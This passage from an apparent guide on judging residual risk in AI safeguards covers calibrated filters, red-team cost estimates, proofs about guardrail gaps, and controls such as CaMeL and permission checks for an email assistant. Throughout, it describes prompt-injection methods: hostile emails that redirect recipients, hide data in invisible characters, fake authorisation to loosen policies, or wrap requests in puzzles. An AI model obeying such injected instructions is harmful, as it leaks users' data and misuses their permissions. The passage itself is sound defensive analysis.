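### Calibrated estimates

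*ProbGuard* (Huang, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is a filter that checks a model's answer while the model is still writing it. It uses the probabilities of the first few tokens to predict how likely the finished answer is to be unsafe, rather than simply labeling it safe or unsafe. To train it, the researchers stopped a model after a few tokens, let it finish the answer in 16 different ways and had a judge program count the unsafe ones.

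Risk estimates are calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the cases given a 20% risk turn out to be unsafe. *ProbGuard* measures this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between predicted and observed risk, where lower is better. Its average score was 79.6% lower than that of the best alternative. Calibration lets the developer set the threshold *t* at a specific risk, such as 5%. An ordinary classifier's score often can't be read as a risk.

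However, the observed risk here is based on the judge's labels. On one collection, the judge wrongly flagged 5.8% of safe answers, so a request that never leads to an unsafe answer could get an "observed" risk of about 6%. Sixteen samples are also too few to measure rare failures, because even if none of them is unsafe, the 95% upper limit on the risk is 17%. *ProbGuard* may still rank requests well by danger, but a supplier shouldn't quote its lowest scores as probabilities.

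Huang and colleagues also report that the largest version of *ProbGuard* kept the success rate of each of six known jailbreak methods at or below 1% on two sets of 100 prompts. One success in 100 attempts puts an upper limit of 4.7% on the true success rate. None of the six methods was designed to beat *ProbGuard*, so that limit applies only to attackers who don't know *ProbGuard* is in use.

A supplier that rents its model from another company may be unable to use *ProbGuard*, because the filter needs the model's token probabilities. Jawad and colleagues point out that Anthropic's developer interface has no option to return them and that OpenAI's reasoning models reject requests for them.

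### Turning test results into money

Managers often want to know what a risk costs. Moulton, O'Brien and Hastings (2025), in *Quantifying Return on Security Controls in LLM Systems*, calculated this for a small question-answering system with access to 100,000 lines of invented names and social security numbers. They attacked it with Garak, a free program that sends a model large numbers of prepared attacks, in five categories such as prompt injection and leaks of personal data. They then estimated the chance of success in each category with Laplace's rule:

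(successes + 1) / (trials + 2)

For the cost of a success, they chose a minimum, a most likely and a maximum value, based on an IBM report on data breaches. A leak of personal data, for example, would cost between $5,000 and $500,000, most likely $50,000. A computer drew 10,000 random outcomes for each category, and the researchers averaged the losses:

| Configuration | Expected loss | Loss avoided per dollar spent |
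| --- | --- | --- |
| No added safeguard | $313,712 | – |
| Access control that keeps the records from the model | $18,966 | $9.83 |
| Automatic removal of names and numbers from retrieved text | $134,425 | $5.97 |
| NeMo Guardrails, checking the model's answers | $312,256 | $0.05 |

The ranking is plausible, and the method makes every assumption visible. The dollar amounts are much less reliable. The researchers assumed that each safeguard costs $30,000 a year, so the last column reflects differences in effect but not in price. They also counted one attack in each category and compared the loss from it with a yearly cost. A company that expects 50 attacks a year, or one every ten years, would get a very different return.

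Laplace's rule, which Moulton and colleagues call conservative, is another weak point. It avoids an estimate of zero, but after *n* trials without a success it gives about 1/*n*, a third of the 95% upper limit. With access control, none of 50 attempts to extract personal data succeeded, and the expected loss in that category was $3,157. At the upper limit, it would be about $10,000.

The researchers ran mostly standard Garak attacks, once for each configuration. Nobody adapted them to the safeguards, so the calculation leaves out the attacker most likely to cause an expensive leak. The model was also small and so easy to attack that all 500 prompt injections succeeded without a safeguard. With a newer model that resists nearly all of Garak's attacks, the same calculation would show almost no loss to avoid, and the company might conclude that it needs no access control.

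It is also unclear why access control stopped all 500 injections. In the experiment, the control made the personal records unavailable, which shouldn't by itself prevent a model from following a hostile instruction. Elsewhere, the paper describes the control as rejecting or rewriting requests, which might explain the result.

### The email assistant in numbers

All the figures in this example are invented. The head of IT asks the supplier for two tests of the complete assistant, with all three safeguards switched on, so that nobody has to guess whether the safeguards fail on the same emails.

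In the first test, the supplier sends 300 unrelated, widely copied hostile emails, and none causes a leak. In the second, hired testers attack this particular product. They get up to 100 attempts at each of 20 scenarios and succeed in five. The head of IT guesses that the company will receive 200 widely copied hostile emails a year and attract one determined attacker with about the testers' skill and patience. She puts the cost of a leak at $50,000.

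| | Copied attacks | Determined attacker |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Measured success rate | 0% of emails | 25% of scenarios |
| 95% upper limit | 1.0% of emails | 46% of scenarios |
| Attacks expected in a year | 200 emails | 1 attacker |
| Expected leaks a year, at the measured rate | 0 | 0.25 |
| Expected leaks a year, at the upper limit | 2.0 | 0.46 |
| Expected yearly cost | $0, or up to $100,000 | $12,500, or up to $23,000 |

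The supplier could make the second test look much better by counting attempts instead of scenarios. Five successes in 1,500 to 2,000 attempts is a rate of about 0.3%. The head of IT needs the share of scenarios in which an attack succeeded, because the attacker will keep trying.

The copied attacks have the higher upper limit only because 300 emails is a small test for an office that receives 200 a year. If the true rate is 1% and the emails are independent, the company would have an 87% chance of at least one leak in a year. To show with 95% confidence that this chance is below 5%, the supplier would need about 11,700 trials without a leak. Automated tests could run that many trials, but finding 11,700 unrelated attacks would be difficult. If the 200 emails are all copies of one message, the chance of any leak falls to 1%, but all 200 may succeed.

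More testing wouldn't reduce the risk from the determined attacker in the same way. A larger sample of scenarios would narrow the range around 25%, but the testers have already shown that they can get in. To lower the 25% figure, the supplier has to change the product or the company has to remove some of the product's permissions.

The two upper limits add up to about 2.5 leaks a year. She can be at least 90% confident in this combined limit, rather than 95%, because either limit could be too low. This confidence accounts for sampling error in the tests, but not for errors in her guesses about how often attackers will try. If there were four determined attackers instead of one, their part of the total would quadruple. Her mail logs can help her estimate how often copied attacks will occur, but they will undercount because the classifier records only the hostile emails it recognises.

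## Can a mathematical proof settle whether a filter has gaps?

A test covers only the emails someone thought to send, whereas a proof could in principle cover every email anyone might write. Researchers have tried to prove that a classifier has no gaps, and also that every set of guardrails must have some. Neither effort settles whether the filter in a product like the email assistant has gaps. The proofs about actual classifiers cover only the last step of the classifier's calculation, and the best-known proof that gaps are unavoidable doesn't support its conclusion.

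### Checking a region instead of a list of prompts

A proof needs an exact statement to prove. For image classifiers, researchers can try to prove that no small change to the pixels alters the decision. Text has no good equivalent of a small pixel change, because changing one word can reverse the meaning of a sentence. *Beyond Red-Teaming* (Kezins, Ekka and colleagues, 2026) therefore works with the numbers inside the classifier.

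The classifiers they examined first turn the whole text into a list of *d* numbers, *x*₁ to *x*_d. The last step multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds up the results and a constant *b*, and squeezes the total into a score between 0 and 1:

*s* = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + … + *w*_d*x*_d + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*))

A larger total always gives a higher score, which makes the following check possible:

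1. The researchers run known harmful prompts through the classifier and record the list of numbers for each. Each list is a point in a space with *d* dimensions.
2. They draw a box around the points, rotated to fit closely. The box has a lowest and a highest value in each dimension.
3. They find the corner of the box with the lowest score, by taking the lowest value wherever the weight is positive and the highest wherever it is negative.
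4. If this corner scores above the threshold *t*, so does every other point in the box, and the box earns a certificate. Otherwise, the box contains at least one point that the classifier would let through.

For example, suppose a classifier uses only two numbers, with weights 2 and −1, *b* = 0 and *t* = 0.5. In the box, the first number runs from 1 to 3 and the second from 0 to 4. The worst corner has a total of 2 × 1 − 4 = −2 and a score of 0.12, so the box has a gap. If the second number ran only from 0 to 1, the worst total would be 1 and the score 0.73, so the box would have no gap.

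Kezins and colleagues trained three classifiers to recognise harmful text, based on the language models BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, and built their boxes from 10,000 toxic prompts. They tried one large box and several smaller ones around clusters of points, each at two thresholds. No configuration produced a certificate for any classifier. Yet in an ordinary test, the Llama classifier had caught all 100 harmful prompts and wrongly flagged only three of 100 harmless ones.

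The gaps are real, but a supplier could have found them without a proof by running the classifier on the 10,000 prompts and reading the scores. Some prompts scored far below the threshold. The lowest score from the Llama classifier was 0.003, against a threshold of 0.80. A single box drawn around all the points has to contain that one, so it was bound to fail. Kezins and colleagues fairly cite these prompts as evidence that the failures are not just a product of the box's shape.

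### What a certificate would mean for an email

Suppose the supplier of the email assistant trained a better classifier and obtained a certificate for its box. The head of IT would know that every point in the box scores above *t*, but not whether next week's hostile email will land in the box. In the researchers' test, a box built from 9,900 toxic prompts for the Llama classifier contained only 23 of 100 new prompts from the same collection. An attacker who adapts would look for wordings that land outside the box.

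A larger box isn't necessarily better. The one for GPT-2 contained 83% of the new toxic prompts but also many harmless ones, which the classifier should let through, so a gap in such a box need not be a mistake.

The proof also leaves out the network that turns text into numbers, which is nearly the whole classifier. It covers only the kinds of harm in the examples, so a proof for a box built from toxic prompts doesn't cover prompt injection. When a check fails, Kezins and colleagues can't tell whether any prompt would produce the worst corner, because they can't turn a point in the box back into text.

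They also tried a probabilistic version, in which they fitted bell-shaped distributions to the harmful points instead of a box and calculated how much of the fitted distribution scores above the threshold. At the threshold that best balanced the two kinds of error, the result was 90% for GPT-2, 80% for Llama and 55% for BERT. With a lower threshold of 0.13, BERT reached 100%, yet at least one of the known toxic prompts scored 0.070 and would still have got through, while the classifier flagged 59 of 100 harmless prompts. The 100% is a share of the fitted distribution, whereas a statistical certificate based on fresh attacks is at least calculated from prompts that somebody sent.

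### Vassilev's theorem

Vassilev (2026) makes the opposite claim in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, published in IEEE Security & Privacy in May. In NIST's announcement of 9 June, he describes the result as a proof that "there is no finite set of guardrails that is universally robust against adversarial prompts". The result builds on Kurt Gödel's 1931 proof that any finite set of mathematical rules leaves some true statements unproved, provided the rules are consistent and cover basic arithmetic.

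In the preprint, Vassilev (2025) treats guardrails as "checkers", programs that confirm a statement if somebody supplies a valid proof of it. He writes Γ for the set of prompts that a policy "deems unacceptable and blocks". The argument then runs as follows:

1. Γ is infinite. Anyone can lengthen an unacceptable prompt by putting a harmless request about the weather in front of it, and the result is still unacceptable.
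2. Choose a number *n*. Only finitely many programs are at most *n* bits long, and each outputs at most one prompt. So for infinitely many prompts *x* in Γ, the statement "every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits" is true.
3. Suppose the checker could confirm this statement for some *x*. Then somebody could write a program that goes through all prompts and all possible proofs until it finds a confirmed case, and outputs that *x*.
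4. This search program is short. Apart from a fixed part, it only has to store *n*, and storing a number as large as a million takes 20 bits. For large *n*, the program is therefore shorter than *n* bits.
5. A program shorter than *n* bits now outputs *x*, although the checker confirmed that no such program exists. So the checker can't confirm the statement for any *x*, even where it is true.

This is essentially a theorem that the mathematician Gregory Chaitin published in 1974, applied to blocked prompts. The argument is sound if the checker never confirms anything false. Vassilev concludes from it that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and make the system output harmful information.

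### Does an unprovable statement let an attack through?

The conclusion doesn't follow, because the unprovable statement is about the length of a program, and a filter doesn't need that length to block a prompt. For example, a filter could block every prompt containing the word "bomb". Infinitely many prompts contain that word, and the filter would block all of them, including some for which no checker can prove the length of the shortest program that outputs them.

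Vassilev also gives a more relevant example of a statement for the checker, that *x* is an adversarial prompt that is unacceptable under the policy. If that statement were true but unprovable for some *x*, a filter that blocks only what it can prove unacceptable would have a gap. But the proof uses the statement about program length. It also draws its prompts from Γ, and by his definition the policy already blocks every prompt in Γ. Even if Γ meant the prompts that a policy *ought* to block, the argument would still need to show that the filter lets a prompt through when the checker can't prove the statement about it.

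A filter that blocks everything shows that the step is missing. Its Γ contains every prompt, so the theorem applies to it, yet no harmful prompt gets past it. Such a filter is useless, but the proof doesn't require a filter to be useful. Any valid argument that gaps are unavoidable must therefore include a condition about the harmless prompts that the filter has to accept.

Even that condition isn't enough if it is weak. A museum's chatbot that accepts only 20 approved questions is of some use and may have no gaps. The question is whether any filter can separate the prompts a product has to accept from those it has to block. This is probably impossible for the email assistant, and the reason is much simpler than Gödel's theorem. A request to forward the quarterly figures to a new address may come from the company's auditor or from an impostor who has copied the auditor's wording. A filter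 that checks only the text must treat both emails alike, so it either misses an attack or blocks an honest request. Vassilev mentions an earlier result of this general kind by Fang and colleagues (2022), who found that detecting unusual inputs is impossible in cases where they overlap with usual ones.

What a filter does when it can't decide also matters. If it accepts whatever it can't prove harmful, it misses the attacks among those inputs. Blocking whatever it can't prove harmless instead causes false alarms, which don't help an attacker.

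Vassilev extends the theorem to real systems, whose models can take in only a limited amount of text at once. The number of possible prompts is therefore finite, so a table with the right decision for each one would be a filter without gaps. Vassilev notes that Earth doesn't have enough resources to go through all the prompts, so nobody could build the table. But the obstacle is the table's size, not logic. The proof of this finite version also has a problem in one of its two cases, where short programs can output every blocked prompt. The statement about program length is then false for all of those prompts. Vassilev counts this case as satisfying the theorem, although the theorem requires a *true* statement that the checker can't confirm.

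*Provably safe systems* (2023) argues, on better grounds, that if a safety property of a computer with finitely many states has no proof, there must be a way to violate it. This is right in principle, because if the property held, somebody could check every state, and the record of those checks would be a proof. But the argument requires that no proof exists, which is a much stronger premise than a particular checker being unable to confirm one. A proof might exist but be too long for anyone to write down.

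As of October 2026, nobody appeared to have published a criticism of Vassilev's proof. Help Net Security's *Every set of AI guardrails can be broken by the right prompt* repeats the claim without examining the argument. His conclusion may still be true of most useful filters, but the good evidence for that comes from attacks, such as those that broke all 12 published defences in the study by Nasr and colleagues. The same evidence supports his practical advice to keep searching for new attacks, keep updating the guardrails and limit the damage when an attack succeeds.

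### A rulebook for programs

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) reaches a conclusion that follows from its premises. In the paper, an AI assistant writes programs, and a gatekeeper reads each program's code and decides whether it may run. A program is safe if it never performs a certain forbidden action. The gatekeeper must back every decision with evidence that a machine can check in finite time, and the programs have no time limit.

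Under these conditions, no finite rulebook can certify all the safe programs and no unsafe ones. Consider a program that goes through the even numbers from 4 upwards and performs the forbidden action if it finds one that isn't the sum of two primes. The program is safe exactly if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians have not proved or refuted in almost 300 years. More generally, a program can run any other program and perform the forbidden action if the other program ever stops. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program, whether it will stop. The gatekeeper has to answer this undecidable question to judge whether such programs are safe, a link that Vassilev's argument lacks.

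The gatekeeper can still avoid admitting anything unsafe by rejecting whatever it can't prove safe, but it will then reject some safe programs too. Pérez-Acle shows how to write such a program for any rulebook of this kind. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety and performs the forbidden action only if it finds one. A sound rulebook can never certify this program, so the program never acts and is therefore safe. The program is about as long as the rulebook's checking code.

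To account for usefulness, Pérez-Acle also distinguishes the programs that a gatekeeper *must* admit from the larger set that it *may* admit. A gatekeeper that meets both obligations and always reaches a decision exists if and only if some decidable set includes every program it must admit and only programs it may admit. A set is decidable if a program can always tell in finite time what belongs to it. If the gatekeeper doesn't have to admit any programs, the empty set meets this condition, and the gatekeeper can block everything.

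A time limit makes the question answerable, but answering it can take a lot of computation. If every program stops after *T* steps, the gatekeeper can run it for *T* steps and check the result. A gatekeeper that is always right can't be much faster than that on every program, because somebody can write a program that runs the gatekeeper on its own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicted. In simulations, Pérez-Acle wrote such a program against each of eight gatekeepers. Only the gatekeeper that used the whole time limit predicted correctly.

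Random programs caused far fewer problems. About 1.6% of the 2.2 million tested were unsafe. Watching for only eight steps missed 30% of the unsafe programs among the longest ones, but watching for 128 steps or more missed none of any length. Pérez-Acle therefore calls the obstruction "adversarial rather than typical", a description that also fits the gap between static and adaptive tests of language-model safeguards.

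The theorem would apply to the email assistant if the assistant wrote and ran its own code without a time limit. It doesn't apply directly to a classifier that reads emails, because an email isn't a program and "hostile" isn't a property of what a program does.

### Filters with less computing power than the model

Ball and colleagues (2025) study a case closer to that of the email classifier. They assume that the filter has less computing power than the model it protects, which is normal because a filter as large as the model would be expensive. Given this and standard assumptions from cryptography, they prove that no efficient prompt filter works for some language models, because an attacker can easily write harmful prompts that such a filter can't tell from harmless ones.

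In this proof, an attacker locks a harmful request inside a puzzle that the model has time to solve but the filter doesn't. The filter could block every such prompt, but it would also block harmless prompts that look the same to it. The proof therefore takes usefulness into account, unlike Vassilev's. Its main limit is that it shows only that models vulnerable to this attack exist, so a supplier would still have to find out whether its own model solves hidden puzzles and acts on the answer.

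Glukhov and colleagues (2023) examine the limits of censoring a model's inputs and outputs. Among other concerns, they note that a user can split a forbidden request into parts that each look harmless, which no filter can detect by judging the parts separately. Vassilev criticises this work, among others, for strong assumptions that may not hold in practice, and presents his own theorem as more general because it assumes only that AI systems compute. But an explicit assumption can be an advantage, because the head of IT can check whether it holds for her system and so whether the result applies. For example, she can find out whether her filter is smaller than her model, or whether it processes whole conversations.

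| Result | Main assumptions | What it establishes | How hard is a gap to find? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kezins and colleagues | Harm means a region drawn around known examples | The classifier's last step would pass some points in the region | Unknown for new text |
| Vassilev | The checker confirms only true statements | Some facts about program length have no proof | Not addressed |
| Pérez-Acle, no time limit | Arbitrary programs; evidence that a machine can check | A rulebook that admits nothing unsafe rejects some safe programs | Easy to write a wrongly rejected program, given the rulebook |
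| Pérez-Acle, time limit | As above, but programs stop after *T* steps | A much faster gatekeeper sometimes errs or abstains | Easy, given the gatekeeper's code |
| Ball and colleagues | Filter weaker than the model; cryptographic assumptions | For some models, no efficient prompt filter works | Easy for the models in the proof |

### What a standard may infer

A proof that a gap exists doesn't show how long an attacker will need to find it. NIST makes this point about Vassilev's theorem, which doesn't give attackers a method for finding one. A theorem that every model has a jailbreak would apply equally to the two models that the UK's AI Security Institute broke, one in minutes and the other in hours, but that difference matters a great deal to a company choosing between them. The verdict under the Common Criteria also depends on how hard a weakness is to exploit, not on whether one exists.

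A standard therefore shouldn't accept "no filter can be perfect" as an explanation for a filter that a stranger can defeat in an afternoon. It also shouldn't cite Vassilev's theorem to reject every claim of complete coverage, since a supplier can prove such a claim for an exact rule such as a word list. The standard should require a supplier that claims to have proved its classifier has no gaps to state which inputs the proof covers, which parts of the classifier the proof leaves out, and how anyone would know that a hostile email is one of the covered inputs.

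## What can controls outside the model guarantee?

A supplier can't prove that the email assistant's model will ignore every hostile email, but it can limit what the model can do after reading one. A supplier that relies on a classifier claims that attacks rarely succeed. If it adds a deterministic control, such as the permission check on outgoing mail, it can also claim that the assistant won't email a file to an outsider even when an attack on the model succeeds, and a reviewer can confirm this from the code. Such controls usually make the product less useful to the customer.

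### The privilege rule

The assistant's code could enforce David C's recommendation that a model processing someone's text should have no more privileges than that person. The code would list everyone whose text is in the input and, before each tool call, check that all of them are allowed to make it. If the input contains one email from the finance director and one from a stranger, the stranger's rights apply. To restore the employee's rights, the code has to start a new input without the stranger's email or anything the model wrote after reading it, because a summary can include an instruction from the email.

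*Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes the same idea in terms of K. J. Biba's integrity model from the 1970s. In Biba's model, a program that reads less trusted data drops to that data's trust level and can't change anything above it. The paper also identifies a weakness in this approach, which depends on somebody labeling every text correctly. If an employee pastes a paragraph from a stranger's email into his own request, the code will treat the paragraph as his.

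Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) is a coarser version that allows an agent at most two of three properties in one session: processing untrustworthy inputs, having access to sensitive systems or private data, and changing things or communicating externally. Meta's imaginary "Email-Bot" has all three. A developer can apply this rule in minutes, but Meta goes too far in labelling every combination of two "safe" in its diagram. An assistant that reads strangers' emails and private files but can't send anything may still give an employee a false summary.

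### CaMeL, step by step

Applied strictly, the privilege rule would stop the assistant from reading a supplier's email and then sending the supplier a file. CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich presented in 2025, makes some tasks like this possible again. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how CaMeL works and how it improves on Willison's earlier two-model design.

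Suppose an employee asks the assistant to send the delivery schedule to the new contact named in the supplier's last email. CaMeL would handle the request roughly like this:

1. A planning model reads the employee's request and nothing else. It writes a short program: find the supplier's last email, extract the contact's address, find the schedule, send it to that address.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary code, runs the program line by line.
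3. To extract the address, the interpreter calls a second model, which reads the email but has no tools. Its answer goes into a variable that the planning model never sees.
4. The interpreter records where each value came from. The address came from the supplier's email, so the interpreter marks it as untrusted.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks a policy. Reading mail is always allowed, but sending requires a trusted recipient. Since this address is untrusted, the interpreter asks the employee to approve it.

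If the email contains a hidden instruction to send the salary file as well, the program does not change, because it is already written. But the instruction could make the second model return the attacker's address. Willison's earlier design had no defence against this; CaMeL defends against it in steps 4 and 5.

On AgentDojo's simulated office tasks, an agent using OpenAI's o3 completed 77% of tasks under attack with CaMeL and 84% without it, according to Narisetty and colleagues. No attack of the kind CaMeL was built to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens. (Tallam and Miller (2025), in *Operationalizing CaMeL*, give a completion rate of 67%, probably from an earlier version of the work.)

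The loss of seven percentage points is close to a best case. With the smaller GPT-4o-mini, CaMeL again stopped every attack but completed less than half as many tasks as an undefended agent, according to *AgentSys* (2026). AgentDojo also suits CaMeL, because an agent can plan most of its tasks in advance. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found that only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed none of six such tasks. *AgentSys* and *DRIFT* present rival defences, so their developers had an interest in CaMeL performing poorly, but this result follows fairly directly from CaMeL's design.

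Li and colleagues then built 60 tasks that all require replanning and contain helpful instructions from third parties, such as a shop's request to log in before paying. CaMeL lost much of its usefulness on these tasks. Almost all of the ten defences tested were too weak or too restrictive for real use. As of October 2026, there was no public sign of a commercial product built on CaMeL.

CaMeL's policies also need tools whose calls have a clear meaning. Code can check the recipient of an email, but it can't tell from screen coordinates whether a click will log the user in or delete a file. For this reason, *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) leaves out the data policies when it adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The adapted agent kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. Attackers couldn't add steps to its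 plan, but they could mislead it about which planned step to take. For example, a fake cookie notice in an advertisement could make the agent click through to the attacker's website.

### Six design patterns

CaMeL is one example of a wider family of designs. Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They describe six patterns, which would work as follows in an email assistant:

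| Pattern | How it works | What a hostile email can still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees their results | Nothing through the model, but the assistant can't summarise mail |
| Plan-then-execute | The model commits to a list of tool calls before reading any mail | Change the content of a planned message |
| Map-reduce | A separate model call reads each email and returns only a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get itself wrongly classified |
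| Dual LLM | One model plans without reading mail; another reads mail without tools | Distort the text that the reading model returns |
| Code-then-execute | The model writes a program, as in CaMeL | Distort values in the program, unless a policy checks them |
| Context minimisation | The code removes the user's request before the model writes its answer | Influence the answer, since this pattern targets hostile requests from users |

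Beurer-Kellner and colleagues apply several of these patterns to an email and calendar assistant and find a gap in each design. With plan-then-execute, an attacker's email can make the assistant look up sensitive information and hide it in a reply in invisible characters. An employee who has to approve the reply may miss them even when reading carefully.

They think a fixed plan would rarely make such an assistant less useful, because the choice of actions shouldn't depend on what an email says. This is probably too optimistic. In one of their own examples, the user asks the assistant to reply to an email with whatever information the sender wants. The plan is always the same (read, search, reply), but the sender decides what the assistant searches for, so a stranger could get next quarter's prices just by asking for them, without any hidden instruction.

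### Contextual Integrity Verification

Some developers claim to have put a guarantee inside the model. *Can AI Keep a Secret?* (Gupta, 2025) presents Contextual Integrity Verification (CIV), which labels each token with its source and a trust level. The system prompt ranks highest, followed by the user, tools, documents and the web. A cryptographic signature prevents outsiders from changing the labels. CIV then sets some of the connections to zero in attention, the part of a language model in which each token draws on others.

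The central theorem is that a less trusted token can't influence the model's internal state at a more trusted one. Gupta reasonably assumes that the keys stay secret and the servers are sound, and acknowledges that CIV doesn't stop attacks between texts of equal trust. But the argument has more serious problems.

The theorem requires that trusted tokens never read untrusted ones. The printed formula instead sets the connection to zero if *T*ᵢ < *T*ⱼ, where token *i* reads from token *j*, so an email couldn't read the system prompt but the system prompt could read the email. This may be a mistake, although another formula in the paper assumes the same direction.

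Even with the formula corrected, the theorem adds little for a typical input. In Llama 3, which Gupta tested, each token can attend only to earlier tokens, so a system prompt at the start is already independent of any email that comes later.

The theorem also doesn't cover the model's answer. In CIV, each new token takes the lowest trust level of anything before it. An answer written after a stranger's email has the email's trust level, so the theorem allows the email to influence the answer, including any tool calls. Code outside the model could still use the trust level to block low-trust tool calls, but that would be another case of the privilege rule.

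In Gupta's tests of CIV, none of 346 attack prompts succeeded. If the prompts were a random sample of future attacks, the 95% upper confidence limit on the attack success rate would be about 0.9%. But the prompts were fixed, and nobody adapted them to CIV. A buyer should treat this as a promising result from a static test and disregard the claim of "absolute protection".

### What these controls leave open

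A guarantee about actions doesn't cover wrong or misleading text. A supplier's email might make the assistant report that an invoice is already approved, and the employee might then pay it himself. CaMeL's developers explicitly exclude such attacks from their goals, according to Narisetty and colleagues.

An attacker can also do harm within the permissions the assistant needs for its work. The permission check lets the assistant write to anyone in the company, so a hostile email could make it ask a colleague, in the employee's name, to ignore a security alert. Actions that are each permitted can also be harmful together. *SoK* (2026), a survey of attacks and defences, notes this gap in CaMeL. For example, one rule might let the assistant copy files to a shared folder, and another might let it invite a customer to that folder.

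Some leaks involve no forbidden transfer of data. For example, if a program fetches a web page once for every unit of a secret number, the website's owner can learn the number by counting visits. CaMeL's developers demonstrated two leaks of this general kind against their own system.

The policy itself may be wrong. Tallam and Miller, who work for a security company, expect large organisations with hundreds of tools to have duplicated and inconsistent rules. Developers can have a model write the policy, but an attacker can then influence the policy. Progent, a defence that checks every tool call against rules, uses a model-written policy by default. Narisetty and colleagues attacked it with emails and other texts that presented the harmful action as already authorised, hoping that the model would loosen the rules.

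Progent held up fairly well. On average across three kinds of task, standard attacks succeeded 25.8% of the time without it and 4.2% with it, and the adaptive attack succeeded 2.6% of the time. The researchers, whose company builds similar defences, admit that they tried one fairly weak attack on one small model. The share of tasks completed under attack also fell from 45.2% to 27.1%. Because the code checks every call, the successful attacks must have used actions the rules allowed.

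Many designs ask the user to approve doubtful cases, which creates approval fatigue. An employee who approves 40 harmless messages a day may stop reading them. Willison mentions the security researcher Troy Hunt, who fell for a phishing email when he was tired from jet lag. Tallam and Miller suggest asking for approval only when an action is risky, which seems sensible. However, none of these sources measures how often users approve an attack.

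### Why jailbreaks need different evidence

Permission checks work against prompt injection because the attacker and the user are different people with different rights. They don't stop a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker. If a user asks a chatbot how to make a nerve agent, the permission checks pass because the user is allowed to ask questions and the chatbot is allowed to answer them, even though the content of the answer is harmful.

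Narisetty and colleagues call harmful speech by a chatbot a content failure and harmful action by an agent an authorisation failure. RedMonk's *Simon Willison on Industry’s Tardy Response to the AI Prompt Injection Vulnerability* discusses a similar confusion between moderation, which stops a model from saying bad things, and security, which stops attacks from leaking data or misusing tools.

Code can check who the user is, but not whether a page of chemistry is dangerous. To judge the chemistry, a supplier needs a classifier or a model trained to refuse, and must test it with attacks to show how well it works, for example by measuring how many hours experts need to find a jailbreak. A standard that required deterministic controls against every attack would therefore rule out general-purpose chatbots. But a standard that accepted a low success rate for every attack would be too lenient on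 an email assistant whose supplier could have blocked outside recipients.

Narrow products are a partial exception. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a chatbot that answers questions about medicines by displaying passages from the official leaflet. The chatbot can't show text that isn't in the leaflet, however the user words the question, but the user might still get it to leave out a warning.

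### Designing for the worst consequence

Gutfraind and Bier (2025), in *From nuclear safety to LLM security*, argue that developers of language-model systems should rely less on estimated probabilities. In conventional risk analysis, the total yearly risk is

*R* = Σ *f*ᵢ*c*ᵢ

where *f*ᵢ is how often the harmful event *i* happens in a year and *c*ᵢ is the damage it does. To use this formula, an analyst has to list the possible events and estimate their frequencies. Gutfraind and Bier consider this impractical for language models, which are new and complex and face attackers who adapt.

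They recommend methods from nuclear engineering, medicine and other fields that work without these estimates. They list more than 100, including systems that fail safely, barriers that stop damage from spreading, and smaller attack surfaces. The permission check fits this approach well. The head of IT can decide that no stranger should be able to extract a file by email, and block outside recipients without knowing how many strangers will try.

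The main objection is that she still needs probabilities to choose between designs. If she judges them only by their worst consequence, as in David C's worst-case test, a model that obeys fewer hostile emails rates no better than one that obeys more. The test also always favours the assistant with the fewest tools, and favours having no assistant even more.

Approval requests raise the same issue. One design might require employees to approve every message, and another only those written after the model has read outside mail. The worst consequence in both is that an inattentive employee approves a false message, so which design is safer depends on how often that happens under each.

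Gutfraind and Bier concede much of this. They expect probabilistic methods to become more cost-effective as data accumulates, and their catalogue even includes choosing actions by estimated probability. They also warn that overlapping safety systems can introduce new kinds of failure, as happened in the Three Mile Island nuclear accident.

The two approaches work best in sequence. The head of IT should first rule out the consequences her company can't bear, by removing tools or adding checks in code. She can then use attack success rates to compare the remaining designs. If the checks work, an error in those rates will do less harm, because the worst outcomes are no longer possible.

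### Both kinds of control in the email assistant

Suppose the supplier redesigns the assistant along these lines. The model that reads mail has no tools. A separate planning model, which receives only the employee's request, decides whether to send anything. The permission check still refuses outside recipients, and the assistant displays its answers as plain text, without images or links, to prevent a leak like EchoLeak.

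| Event | Deterministic control | Work left for probabilistic safeguards |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A stranger's email tells the assistant to send him a file | Permission check refuses the recipient | None, if the check covers every way of sending mail |
| An answer leaks data through an image or link | Plain-text display | None, if the code removes every kind of link |
| A stranger's email tells the assistant to write to a colleague | The planning model never sees the email | None for new messages; some for the wording of messages the employee asked for |
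| A stranger's email distorts a summary | None | Classifier on incoming mail; a model trained to resist injections |
| An employee asks for help writing a blackmail letter | None | The model's own refusals; a classifier on its output |

The first three rows depend on the quality of ordinary code, which the supplier can review and repair. The redesign does little for the last two, so the supplier would still have to test the classifier and the model against adaptive attackers.

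The new assistant is also less convenient. It can't write to customers, and it can't read an invitation and decide by itself whether to add the meeting to the calendar. The supplier could allow outside recipients whose addresses the employee types in himself. This would weaken the guarantee, because a hostile email could cause the assistant to add confidential details to a message the employee meant to send. If the head of IT wants this feature, she has to accept a risk that again depends partly on the classifier.

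## What should a residual-risk statement contain?

The head of IT needs a description of the remaining risk from the supplier before she decides whether employees may use the assistant to write to outsiders, and a standard needs to specify what form that description takes. The standard could require a general warning, a maximum failure rate, a limit on the damage that bypassing the safeguards can cause, or a structured disclosure of what the supplier tested and found. A structured disclosure that also covers this damage would help her most, but it would take the supplier the most work.

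### Four ways to word the remaining risk

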